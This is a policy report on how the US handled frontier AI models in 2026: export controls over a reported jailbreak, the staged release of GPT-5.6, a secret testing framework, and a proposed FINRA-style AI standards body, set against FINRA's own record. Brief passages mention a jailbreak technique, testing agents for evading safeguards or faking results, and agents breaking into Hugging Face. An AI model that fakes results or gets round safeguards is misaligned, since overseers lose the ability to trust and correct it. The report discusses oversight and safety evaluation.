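The signed order favors the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and Pentagon officials. The order names neither Commerce nor NIST in that decision, although the Commerce Secretary had gained a part in designing the review. Later in June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

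There is a good case for involving the intelligence agencies. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for them not to have early access to advanced models. Görgen objects on grounds of accountability. The Food and Drug Administration takes public comment on its rules, and companies can challenge its decisions in court, while intelligence agencies keep most of their work secret.

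The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign networks and can use the flaws that a model finds, so it might sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unpatched. Giving the Treasury the lead on the clearinghouse reduces this problem a little, since the clearinghouse exists to get flaws patched.

### Anthropic disables two models

On June 12, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, restricted two models that Anthropic had already released. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export rules can treat sharing technology with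 a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised it. Anthropic said the letter gave no details and that, as far as it could tell, the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. The demonstration it saw had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban was hampering defensive work.

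Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the repair suggests that the problem was narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes a single filter tuned to block the one technique that Amazon researchers had flagged. Still, Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that worked broadly, so officials had reason to worry about the safeguards. Amazon also had conflicting interests, since it sells access to Claude through its cloud business and builds competing models. Because the government did not publish the directive, outsiders could not easily judge whether the response was proportionate.

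On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again. CAISI reviewed the new safeguards, and on June 30 Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. According to Baran, Lutnick's letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to require licenses again if Anthropic did not keep them.

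Sacks had therefore been partly right. Within six weeks of his call, a developer was making promises about future releases while the government kept the option of requiring a license. But the government got those promises through export controls, which did not depend on the executive order. Stopping the order for good would have left that power in place and ended the only attempt to write down a procedure.

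### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. The Office of the National Cyber Director and Kratsios's science office asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6* (Raj, 2026) called this the first time the government had tried to limit a frontier model's release in advance. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026) reported that the administration approved customers case by case.

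OpenAI judged that the model had not reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability by the company's own measure. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the test conditions. The government had no finished threshold to compare with that judgment because the agencies had until August to write one.

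OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after 13 days. It had accepted the limit as the quickest way to a full launch, but said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reported.

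### The complaint about unpredictability

Neither company argued that the government should stay out. Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent and fair process set by law, but that the June directive had not met that standard. It warned that treating every narrow jailbreak the same way would essentially stop all new releases. OpenAI asked for "a repeatable process."

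Their complaint was justified. In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic had worked with the American government, the British institute and private testers, who spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. That cooperation did not prevent an order that took effect immediately, on a Friday evening. Another developer planning a July launch could not have known what level of ability would trigger an intervention, which office would intervene, or how long the intervention would last. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the lack of a set process as the biggest lesson of the episode. One proposed solution was an industry-funded regulator.

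### The unpublished framework

The order gave the agencies until August 1 to write the framework. On August 3 the White House said the framework was final, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. In June the White House had publicly pressed Meta to submit its models, as *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) found that the administration had no plans to publish the framework.

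Most of what is publicly known about the framework's terms comes from people familiar with the discussions. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing said that the framework didn't clearly define either condition. Developers can submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. The government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs access in detail.

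The framework would also reportedly limit how the developer's own employees use the model during the review. That could close a gap, because a company can run an unreleased model internally for months, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran partly on an unreleased model. Developers might find this the most burdensome term, since their engineers may already rely on the model.

Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. That would exclude the Chinese models that worry Washington most, although their makers probably wouldn't have volunteered them anyway. American companies that publish their weights disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They would avoid a delay in releasing their models, but customers might prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

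Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime." Both criticisms may be fair, because a company can legally refuse the review, but after June it would have to wonder whether Commerce would respond with export controls.

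There is no public count of the models that have gone through the finished framework. Forlini lists the releases that the government had reviewed or received early by the start of August, but all of them came before the framework was final.

| Model | How the government was involved | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce imposed export controls after release | Offline from June 12; Mythos partly restored June 26, Fable on July 1 |
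| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices asked for a limited release | About 20 approved organizations from June 26; public release July 9 |
| Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Google provided the model before release | Not disclosed |

The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A hospital choosing between two new models therefore has no official list to check whether the government examined either one.

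## The proposed industry-funded standards body and the draft order that stalled

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on July 14, 2026, five days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. It proposed making the review of new models more orderly through an American standards body that AI companies would mostly fund and the federal government would oversee. Three days later Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary had helped develop a similar plan. By late August a draft executive order had circulated inside the administration and stalled.

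Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, had already published a proposal for a FINRA-style AI regulator in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. The industry also already had a group that coordinates work on risk, the Frontier Model Forum, and every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it. But as Lawfare pointed out, the forum has no legal authority or government supervisor, and membership is voluntary.

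### What Hassabis proposed

The board would include independent technical experts and people from open-source AI, whose developers publish models for anyone to download and change. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority, including some winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Industry and government would also have seats. He left open who would appoint the members.

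Industry would provide most of the funding. The body would need a lot of money to compete with AI companies for staff and to pay for enough computing power for large-scale tests. CAISI has already struggled to match the companies' salaries.

The body would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its maker as a "Frontier Lab." This would apply whatever country the lab came from and whether it published the model's weights. Everyone else, including most startups and universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their networks, vet key employees and pay for enough safety research. Hassabis told Axios that companies would want the label because being tested would show that they mattered.

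Developers would share a frontier model up to 30 days before releasing it. The body would test for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and other high-risk fields, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security was involved. It would also test agents for attempts to get around safeguards and for signs of deception. A tester might give an agent a task it cannot finish and see whether it admits this or fakes a result. The body would also check some design practices, such as watermarking AI-generated images and having models produce text that lets people follow their reasoning.

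Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them private, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and drop any that had become too easy.

Submitting a model would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust," a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the American market. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs.

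Hassabis gives the slowdown power half a sentence, although it is the most drastic part of the plan. He does not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would happen to a company that refused to slow down. Rivals that agree to slow down also risk accusations of collusion. According to an AFP story that a Bulgarian site published as *Китай ще ни изпревари*, even a body that the industry set up itself would need a law to protect it from that charge.

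### Tern's model in review

Suppose the body exists and Tern Labs, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, plans to launch its model on November 1. The body has set thresholds of 60 percent on a collection of hacking tasks and 70 percent on a biology exam. Tern's model scores 66 percent on the hacking tasks and 58 percent on the biology exam.

It isn't clear that this model counts as a frontier model. Hassabis writes of "certain thresholds on a set of benchmarks," which could mean that a model must meet any one threshold or all of them. If it must meet all of them, a model that is excellent at hacking but weak in biology would not be reviewed. We assume here that meeting one is enough.

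Tern hands the model over on October 2. Tern could have waited until October 25, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. Halfway through the review, the testers find that the model can break into infusion pumps, and they tell Tern.

In the voluntary phase, Tern can fix the model or launch it anyway, as it could under an agreement with CAISI. In the compulsory phase, the model fails and stays out of the American market until Tern fixes it. Tern might want to appeal, perhaps because the test used an old version of the pump's software, but Hassabis's outline has no appeals process.

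If Tern fixed the problem and launched, and a researcher found a way around the new safeguard two weeks later, Tern would work with the standards body on a repair. Anthropic had no such procedure to follow in June, when Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The review would leave one gap, which is internal use before the review starts. Tern's engineers could have been using the model since August, but the 30 days begin only as a release approaches.

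### The Treasury's version

On July 17 Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a body similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal, and Trump had not seen it.

The proposal appealed to banks, which wanted protection from AI-led cyberattacks, and to AI companies, which wanted to know what to expect after the government's interventions in June. It would give both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had sped up their work after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which helped set off a fall in AI stocks.

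The SEC knows little about testing AI models, but it has experience supervising private regulators. According to *A FINRA for AI?*, an analysis for Fortune (Kahn, 2026), it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to them. It was less clear what the commission would supervise here, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies, though each was considering a stock market listing.

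Much of the Treasury plan was undecided or unreported, as the six questions from the first section show.

| Question | Hassabis's plan | Treasury proposal, as Eastland and Cook reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The new body, at first in consultation with developers | AI and financial companies would help; the procedure was unsettled |
| Who does the checking? | The body, with federal agencies, national laboratories and outside auditors | The new regulator; the kinds of tests were undecided |
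| Who pays? | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Is joining compulsory? | No at first, then yes for the American market | Not stated, but closer to the voluntary order of June than to export controls |
| What happens to a firm that refuses or fails? | Nothing at first; later it could not deploy the model in the United States | Not reported |
| Who oversees the overseer? | The federal government, through an agency he did not name | The SEC, in a role still undecided |

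Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration before he published his essay, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence. None of the reporting establishes which plan influenced the other.

His essay got an unusually warm reception. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who rarely agree, both called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, whose call to Trump had helped stop the May order, saw merit in the idea and preferred it to direct federal regulation. Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead wanted a federal agency with the power to block unsafe models.

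### Can companies fund their own examiner?

About a week after the essay, the Council on Foreign Relations published the most detailed critique of the design, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. They thought that a FINRA-style body could work and that its success would depend on choices nobody had made yet. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the NSA and Elham Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST, and both agencies had a stake in testing.

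Their first worry is funding. They compare the plan to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them. The comparison is only partly fair, because an issuer that disliked a strict agency could go to another one, whereas Tern would have only one standards body. But Tern could still leave during the voluntary phase and stop funding the body. If five developers split the budget equally, one departure would cost the body 20 percent of its income.

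FINRA's record gives some reason for concern. Kahn quotes Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them occasionally than spend what it takes to obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky brokerages "restricted," it applied the label to none, while the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, which may make it quicker to see a brokerage as a problem, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

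Hassabis's answer is to give the board an independent majority. But FINRA already has more public governors than industry ones, and Nguyen and colleagues report a lingering concern that public members can develop their own conflicts of interest and gradually shift the board's priorities. An AI board would also have fewer outsiders to choose from, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a frontier developer or hope to.

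Graham Steele (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, he argues that self-regulatory bodies can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. His argument is compatible with a standards body that tests models, as long as a public agency can overrule that body. It counts against any version in which the SEC mostly leaves the body alone.

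The case for industry funding is that public funding has been scarce, as CAISI's flat budget shows. Kahn also thought that sparing taxpayers the cost would help sell the plan to the Trump White House.

### Access, secrets and unreliable tests

Even a well-funded and independent body would need access to the models. Developers currently grant access one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements, and can refuse. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the practical argument for starting with a voluntary system but told Kahn that it needed a clear and precise plan for becoming compulsory. Hassabis would make the system compulsory once the tests have been shown to work, but he sets no date and names no one to decide whether they do. A developer that preferred the voluntary system could therefore keep delaying the change by pointing to another flaw in the tests.

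Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said more bluntly that voluntary compliance makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard," according to TechCentral. He pointed out that international standards bodies such as the Basel committee on banking worked because countries that ignored them faced real consequences. But after the cancelled signing in May, a plan that made compliance mandatory from the start would have had little chance politically.

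Nguyen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a developer commits money and access together for several years, so that it cannot quietly withdraw either. The access would include models the developer uses only internally, which would close the gap in Tern's review.

Unlike FINRA, which might learn that a brokerage has cheated its customers, the body could discover new ways to attack a power grid, so its findings would themselves be dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for foreign spies. Giving intelligence agencies control would protect the secrets but risk turning the body into an arm of those agencies without their usual safeguards. Excluding them entirely could mean that nobody looks for the models' most serious abilities until an adversary finds them.

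The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would therefore set three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for the government. A small group of intelligence officials with security clearances could tell the testers what real attackers do, but would not write the tests. For Tern's model, a hospital might see a failing grade for hacking, Tern would get a full account of the pump problem, and the NSA would get the working attack. Setting these levels in advance matters because officials tend to classify more over time if there is no agreed limit. The order to CAISI to stop publishing suggests this worry is realistic.

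The tests may also not be good enough to carry legal weight. Scores bunch together at the top as models improve, testers often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certified model may change the following week. CAISI's own results show that whether a model counts as frontier can depend on the benchmark chosen. A threshold of 85 percent on the graduate science questions would have classified both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as frontier models, while a threshold of 70 percent on the abstract reasoning test would have excluded DeepSeek's model.

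Quarterly updates and private tests, which Hassabis wants, would help with the first problem but do little about models that change after certification. Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring than a single model on a single day, and they want the body to state openly that its early results are provisional. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with a pass-or-fail gate, because a regulator that calls its own results provisional will have trouble defending a decision to keep a product off the market.

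### Foreign governments and Chinese models

Hassabis hoped an American body would be the starting point for international standards. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may be reluctant to accept the judgments of a body that American companies pay for. TechCentral, a South African publication, objected that African countries would have no say in which models reached them. Nguyen and colleagues propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting money for studying harms such as loss of privacy.

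The standards body might also earn foreign trust by doing good work. Kahn notes that many countries' drug regulators rely heavily on the decisions of the Food and Drug Administration, though they did not design it and have no seats on it. But that trust took decades to build, and the agency was founded with taxpayers' money rather than drug companies'.

The plan would be harder to enforce on Chinese developers. The compulsory phase would reach a Chinese developer that wanted American customers, because it could not sell to them without passing, but not one that published its weights, as Moonshot planned to do with Kimi K3. American cloud companies could be told not to host such a model, but a criminal in another country could still download it and run it on rented computers. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months open-source models beyond any government's control could have dangerous hacking,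 biological and nuclear abilities. His plan nominally covers such models but does not explain how anyone would make their developers take part.

Kahn adds that no market rule could cover a powerful model that a government builds for its own military and never offers for sale.

Even within the United States, the body would not prevent a repeat of what happened in June. The Commerce Department would keep its power to impose export controls and could use it against a model that had passed every test. A published result might make such an order more embarrassing to defend, but only Congress could make it illegal.

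### Separating three jobs

Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to split the work into three separately funded parts instead of creating a single body that does everything.

One group would write the specifications that define "safe" and "tested," and none of its money could come from AI companies. The companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, through an engineering organization such as MLCommons, so that different testers got comparable results. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Under the proposal, RAND, which has decades of experience with classified research, could be paired with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

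Tern's money might help build a simulated hospital network with infusion pumps, though it would not fund the writing of the rule on how often a model may break into such a network. Tern could complain that the simulation was unrealistic, but it could not lobby for an easier rule by threatening the rule-writers' budget.

This deals with the money problem better than an independent board does, but it raises two other problems. The proposal does not identify where the neutral money would come from, and Congress, the obvious source, has not been generous so far. It is also vague about who would pay the evaluators. If the multiyear commitments from developers are meant to cover evaluation, the evaluators would still get some of their income from the companies they evaluate. A fixed payment over several years would at least be harder to use as a threat than a fee for each test.

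### The draft order stalls

Hassabis wanted the body in operation before the end of 2026, which looked possible for a few weeks. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the administration had circulated a draft executive order, citing two people who had seen it. The draft called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that make state-of-the-art models. By August 28, Hess (2026) had relayed in *US still pinning down AI approach* that progress had stopped. At the same time, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies.

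The draft order was probably a later version of the Treasury proposal. Both came from the same administration within about six weeks of each other and described the same sort of body, but no public document connects them.

The best evidence about why the draft order stalled is a mid-September Wall Street Journal story, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. According to people familiar with the matter, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk talked to Trump about their concerns with "one plan for an industry-funded regulator" and stalled it. The description and timing fit the draft order, so it is fairly safe to infer that they are the same plan.

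The three men's objections are less certain. Musk had publicly called Hassabis's framework a good starting point in July, so either the draft differed from the essay in a way he disliked or his praise was mostly politeness. His company, xAI, was also the only major developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, and he may not have wanted his rivals to help run a regulator. Huang and Zuckerberg had been urging Trump to regulate lightly in general. These explanations are guesses based on the men's known positions and interests.

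Two other explanations are plausible but have less evidence to support them. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework at the start of August, which may have made a new body seem less urgent. Lawyers working on the order may also have struggled to find a legal basis for it, since the SEC's authority over private regulators comes from securities laws.

In mid-September, after Amodei had called for slower AI development, Trump wrote that the only control AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. Hours later he phoned in to a live recording of the podcast Sacks co-hosts, where Huang put him on speaker, and told the audience that AI would not take over the world. Wiles and Bessent had been meeting almost daily with other officials to discuss safeguards and were trying to win him over. The people who wanted less regulation seem to have had better access to him, or at least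 more success in persuading him.

By then Sacks had lost enthusiasm for the idea, or perhaps had only ever supported half of it. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported his view that developers should be disciplined by product liability lawsuits over harmful products, not by an approval regime. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic." His position is consistent with a voluntary standards body but not with the compulsory second phase of Hassabis's plan.

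### September to December

The companies tried to continue without the White House. In mid-September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a body to assess and monitor AI risks, according to an AFP report in Mediafax's *Giganții inteligenței artificiale vor să creeze propriul organism de supraveghere*. Such a body could start testing without an executive order, but it could not make Meta or xAI join, and the antitrust problem would remain.

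On September 29 six companies instead signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new task force on AI. Clayton had chaired the SEC in Trump's first term and so knew the FINRA model well, but he did not propose copying it. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he argued existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI.

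Hassabis, who had moved from chief executive to chairman of Google DeepMind in August, kept arguing for a standards body. At a conference in Dublin in October, he said the world would eventually need an international one, with certification in proportion to the risk, according to Halpin and Foo's Reuters report, *Hassabis, de Google DeepMind, qualifie les piratages liés à l'IA*.

The nearest thing to a revival came at a White House meeting on November 12, where Clayton said he was working with the accord's signers on common standards for the industry, according to a Bloomberg report in Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*. Setting such standards is one of the jobs Hassabis wanted his proposed body to do, but the officials were not reported to have discussed a new organization to write or enforce them. Huang, one of the three executives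 who had reportedly stalled the regulator, had by then resigned from Nvidia.

By early December the administration had given no public sign of taking up the draft order again. The draft had circulated privately the first time, so work could have resumed unnoticed. Clayton's task force has 120 days to recommend how the government should respond to AI's risks, which gives it until about the end of January 2027.

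## How the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority works and what the law allows

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's plan and the Treasury's, writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines and fines the firms, and can put them out of business. Its power comes from laws that Congress passed over a period of 45 years. An AI body set up by executive order would start without any such laws to support it.

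### From voluntary to compulsory membership

In the 1930s the stock exchanges policed their own members, but thousands of dealers traded elsewhere, and the SEC had too few staff to watch them. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of these dealers register with the SEC and discipline their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in 1939. In 2007 it absorbed the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

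Joining was voluntary at first, but the act allowed the association to forbid its members to give outsiders better prices than they gave the general public. A dealer who stayed out could not buy at wholesale from members, so most dealers joined. For a time, the SEC itself supervised the dealers who had not joined. That ended in 1983, when Congress required nearly every broker who deals with the public to join.

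Hassabis also wants a voluntary body that later becomes compulsory, and the NASD's early years suggest that commercial pressure can get firms to join before they have to. But that pressure also came from a statute. Without one, AI developers who agreed to deny outsiders good terms would risk an antitrust suit.

FINRA proposes a rule, the SEC asks for public comment, and in most cases the rule takes effect only if the SEC approves it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and courts have given that power considerable weight.

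### Who pays and who governs

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. The number of firms is shrinking while the workforce grows. InvestmentNews' *FINRA industry snapshot shows broker headcount growth as dual registration dominates* reports 639,723 registered representatives at the end of 2025. FINRA's *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of $1.6234 billion for 2026, about 160 times CAISI's annual budget.

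Much of FINRA's money comes from fees on its member firms' income and on trades. A brokerage that resents a ruling cannot stop paying without leaving the business, and FINRA has so many payers that losing one would barely affect its budget. An AI body with a handful of large members would still be vulnerable to pressure from them even if membership were compulsory, since each could lobby hard to shrink its budget.

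FINRA budgets no income from fines and lets its board spend them only on listed purposes, so staff don't need to find violations to fund their own salaries (FINRA 2026). An AI oversight body could easily adopt the same rules.

In 2025 FINRA had net income of $252.8 million, mostly from investment returns, and gave its members $150 million in rebates (FINRA, 2026). FINRA told the firms that its board approved the rebate because fees had come in higher than expected (FINRA, 2026). A rebate is reasonable for a membership organization, but this one was twice the fines FINRA imposed that year, and a public agency might have hired more examiners with the money.

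Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from inside it because of a scandal. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market, which the NASD then ran, almost never quoted popular stocks in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the dealers had too much influence over the NASD and that it had failed to police them. To settle the case, the NASD agreed to give outsiders at least half the seats on its board.

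Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reported in November that FINRA had asked the SEC to allow an industry majority on its board instead of a public one. Bureaucracy Times is a minor site, so the report needs some caution. If it is right and the SEC agrees, FINRA will lose the independent majority that Hassabis wanted for his own board.

### One case, from charges to appeal

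FINRA's examiners visit firms regularly, and more often where they see more risk. Other cases start with customer complaints. The staff can demand documents and testimony, and FINRA can expel a firm just for refusing. Before bringing charges, the staff usually send a warning called a Wells notice, which gives the firm a chance to respond. Most firms settle. The rest go before a panel of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. A firm that loses can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court.

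Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City brokerage that handled very cheap stocks, fought FINRA at almost every stage. In 2019 FINRA charged it with, among other things, raising customers' account fee to $5,000 a month and taking securities from their accounts. In March 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine expelled and told it to pay $2.3 million. Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality* calls the payment a fine, but Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* describes it as restitution to customers.

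Alpine appealed to the council, which put the expulsion on hold. The panel had also ordered the firm to stop the disputed practices in the meantime. FINRA's staff accused Alpine of ignoring that order and opened an expedited proceeding, in which a hearing officer could expel the firm at once. Alpine sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body do this.

Chief Justice John Roberts refused in March 2025 to halt FINRA's proceedings against Alpine Securities, and FINRA expelled the firm, according to AltsWire's *Alpine Securities Expelled by FINRA Amid Federal Court Fight Over Regulator's Constitutionality*. The lawsuit was still going in the spring of 2026, seven years after the charges. An appeal that slow would not help an AI developer. If a standards body wrongly kept Tern Labs' model off the market, the model would be obsolete before anyone ruled.

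### Madoff, Stanford and the record since

FINRA's worst known failures came to light in 2008 and 2009, when two huge frauds collapsed. Both were run by men who owned brokerages that FINRA examined. Bernard Madoff, who had once sat on the NASD's board, had been paying old clients with new clients' money and reporting fake profits. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his own bank in Antigua.

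FINRA's board asked a special committee under Charles Bowsher, a former head of Congress's audit office, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee reported in 2009 that at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings about Stanford between 2003 and 2005. The staff missed several chances to act, partly because they were unsure whether bank certificates counted as securities and so fell under FINRA's authority. Madoff ran his fraud through his firm's investment advisory business. FINRA had authority to examine the firm's brokerage but not the advisory business. The committee found that examiners had still come across facts they should have pursued.

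An AI tester could make the same mistake. If its authority covered only models about to be released, it might see signs of trouble in a model the developer used internally and decide that dealing with them was someone else's responsibility.

The SEC missed Madoff too, despite repeated and detailed complaints, so FINRA's private status doesn't explain the failure. No self-regulatory organization covers investment advisers, which leaves their examination mostly to the SEC and the states. In 2011, the SEC's staff reported that the commission had examined only 9 percent of its registered advisers in the previous year. At that rate, an adviser would be examined about once every 11 years. The best argument for self-regulation in finance seems to me to be that the realistic alternative may be hardly any inspection. CAISI's budget suggests that the same could be true of AI.

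Enforcement has weakened recently, at least as measured by the number of disciplinary actions. FINRA reported 431 in 2025, 22 percent fewer than the year before, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland published in ThinkAdvisor (2026). Fines rose from $59 million to $75 million, but one firm, Robinhood Securities, paid $26 million of that. Without it, fines would have fallen by about 15 percent. FINRA's *Key Statistics*, which counts actions differently, lists 730 new ones in 2024, along with $24 million in restitution and four expelled firms.

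Brian Rubin, one of the lawyers behind the Eversheds count, gave InvestmentNews some innocent explanations for the drop: customers complain less in a rising stock market, there are fewer firms to discipline, and FINRA has been settling problems with firms before they become cases. InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* reported that another law firm, CSG Law, called the drop a "significant reining-in" of enforcement and said that small firms still bore too much of it. FINRA disputed CSG Law's figures on small brokerages.

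The latest outside review of FINRA's enforcement program, which FINRA published on June 30, 2026, focused mainly on fairness to firms. Its 24 recommendations include a neutral decision-maker for disputes over document requests, a general five-year limit on bringing charges, and easier credit for cooperation, according to Mondaq's *FINRA’s Review Of Its Enforcement Program*. Firms that can lose their livelihoods deserve fair procedures, but it is telling that after two years of complaints from brokers and falling case numbers, the self-regulator's main reform effort would make its own investigations harder. FINRA does still impose severe penalties. In 2026 it expelled Reid & Rudiger, a brokerage that had traded excessively in its customers' accounts, according to FINRA's *News Releases & Statements*.

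### How much power a private body may hold

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, executive power to the president and judicial power to the courts. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, none of them may hand that power to a private group, but a private group may help a public agency that stays in charge.

Two coal cases show how far Congress can go in giving regulatory power to private companies. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. Congress then passed a law under which local boards of producers could only propose minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940 because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance."

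In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed a private company to help the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone and internet subsidy. The commission appoints the company's board and approves its budget, and anyone harmed by the company's decisions can ask the commission to review them from scratch. Legis1, a policy news service, interprets the ruling as allowing a private body to make recommendations as long as they need an agency's approval, however readily the agency gives it.

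FINRA's rulemaking fits this doctrine easily. Its discipline is harder to defend, because FINRA acts first and the SEC reviews the decision later, and only if asked. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that FINRA could not expel it before the SEC could review the decision. Expulsion would force Alpine to close its securities business, and winning at the SEC later could not restore it, as the legal blog Notice & Comment explains. The court did not limit FINRA's other powers. One of the three judges, Justin Walker, wrote separately and would have gone further against FINRA.

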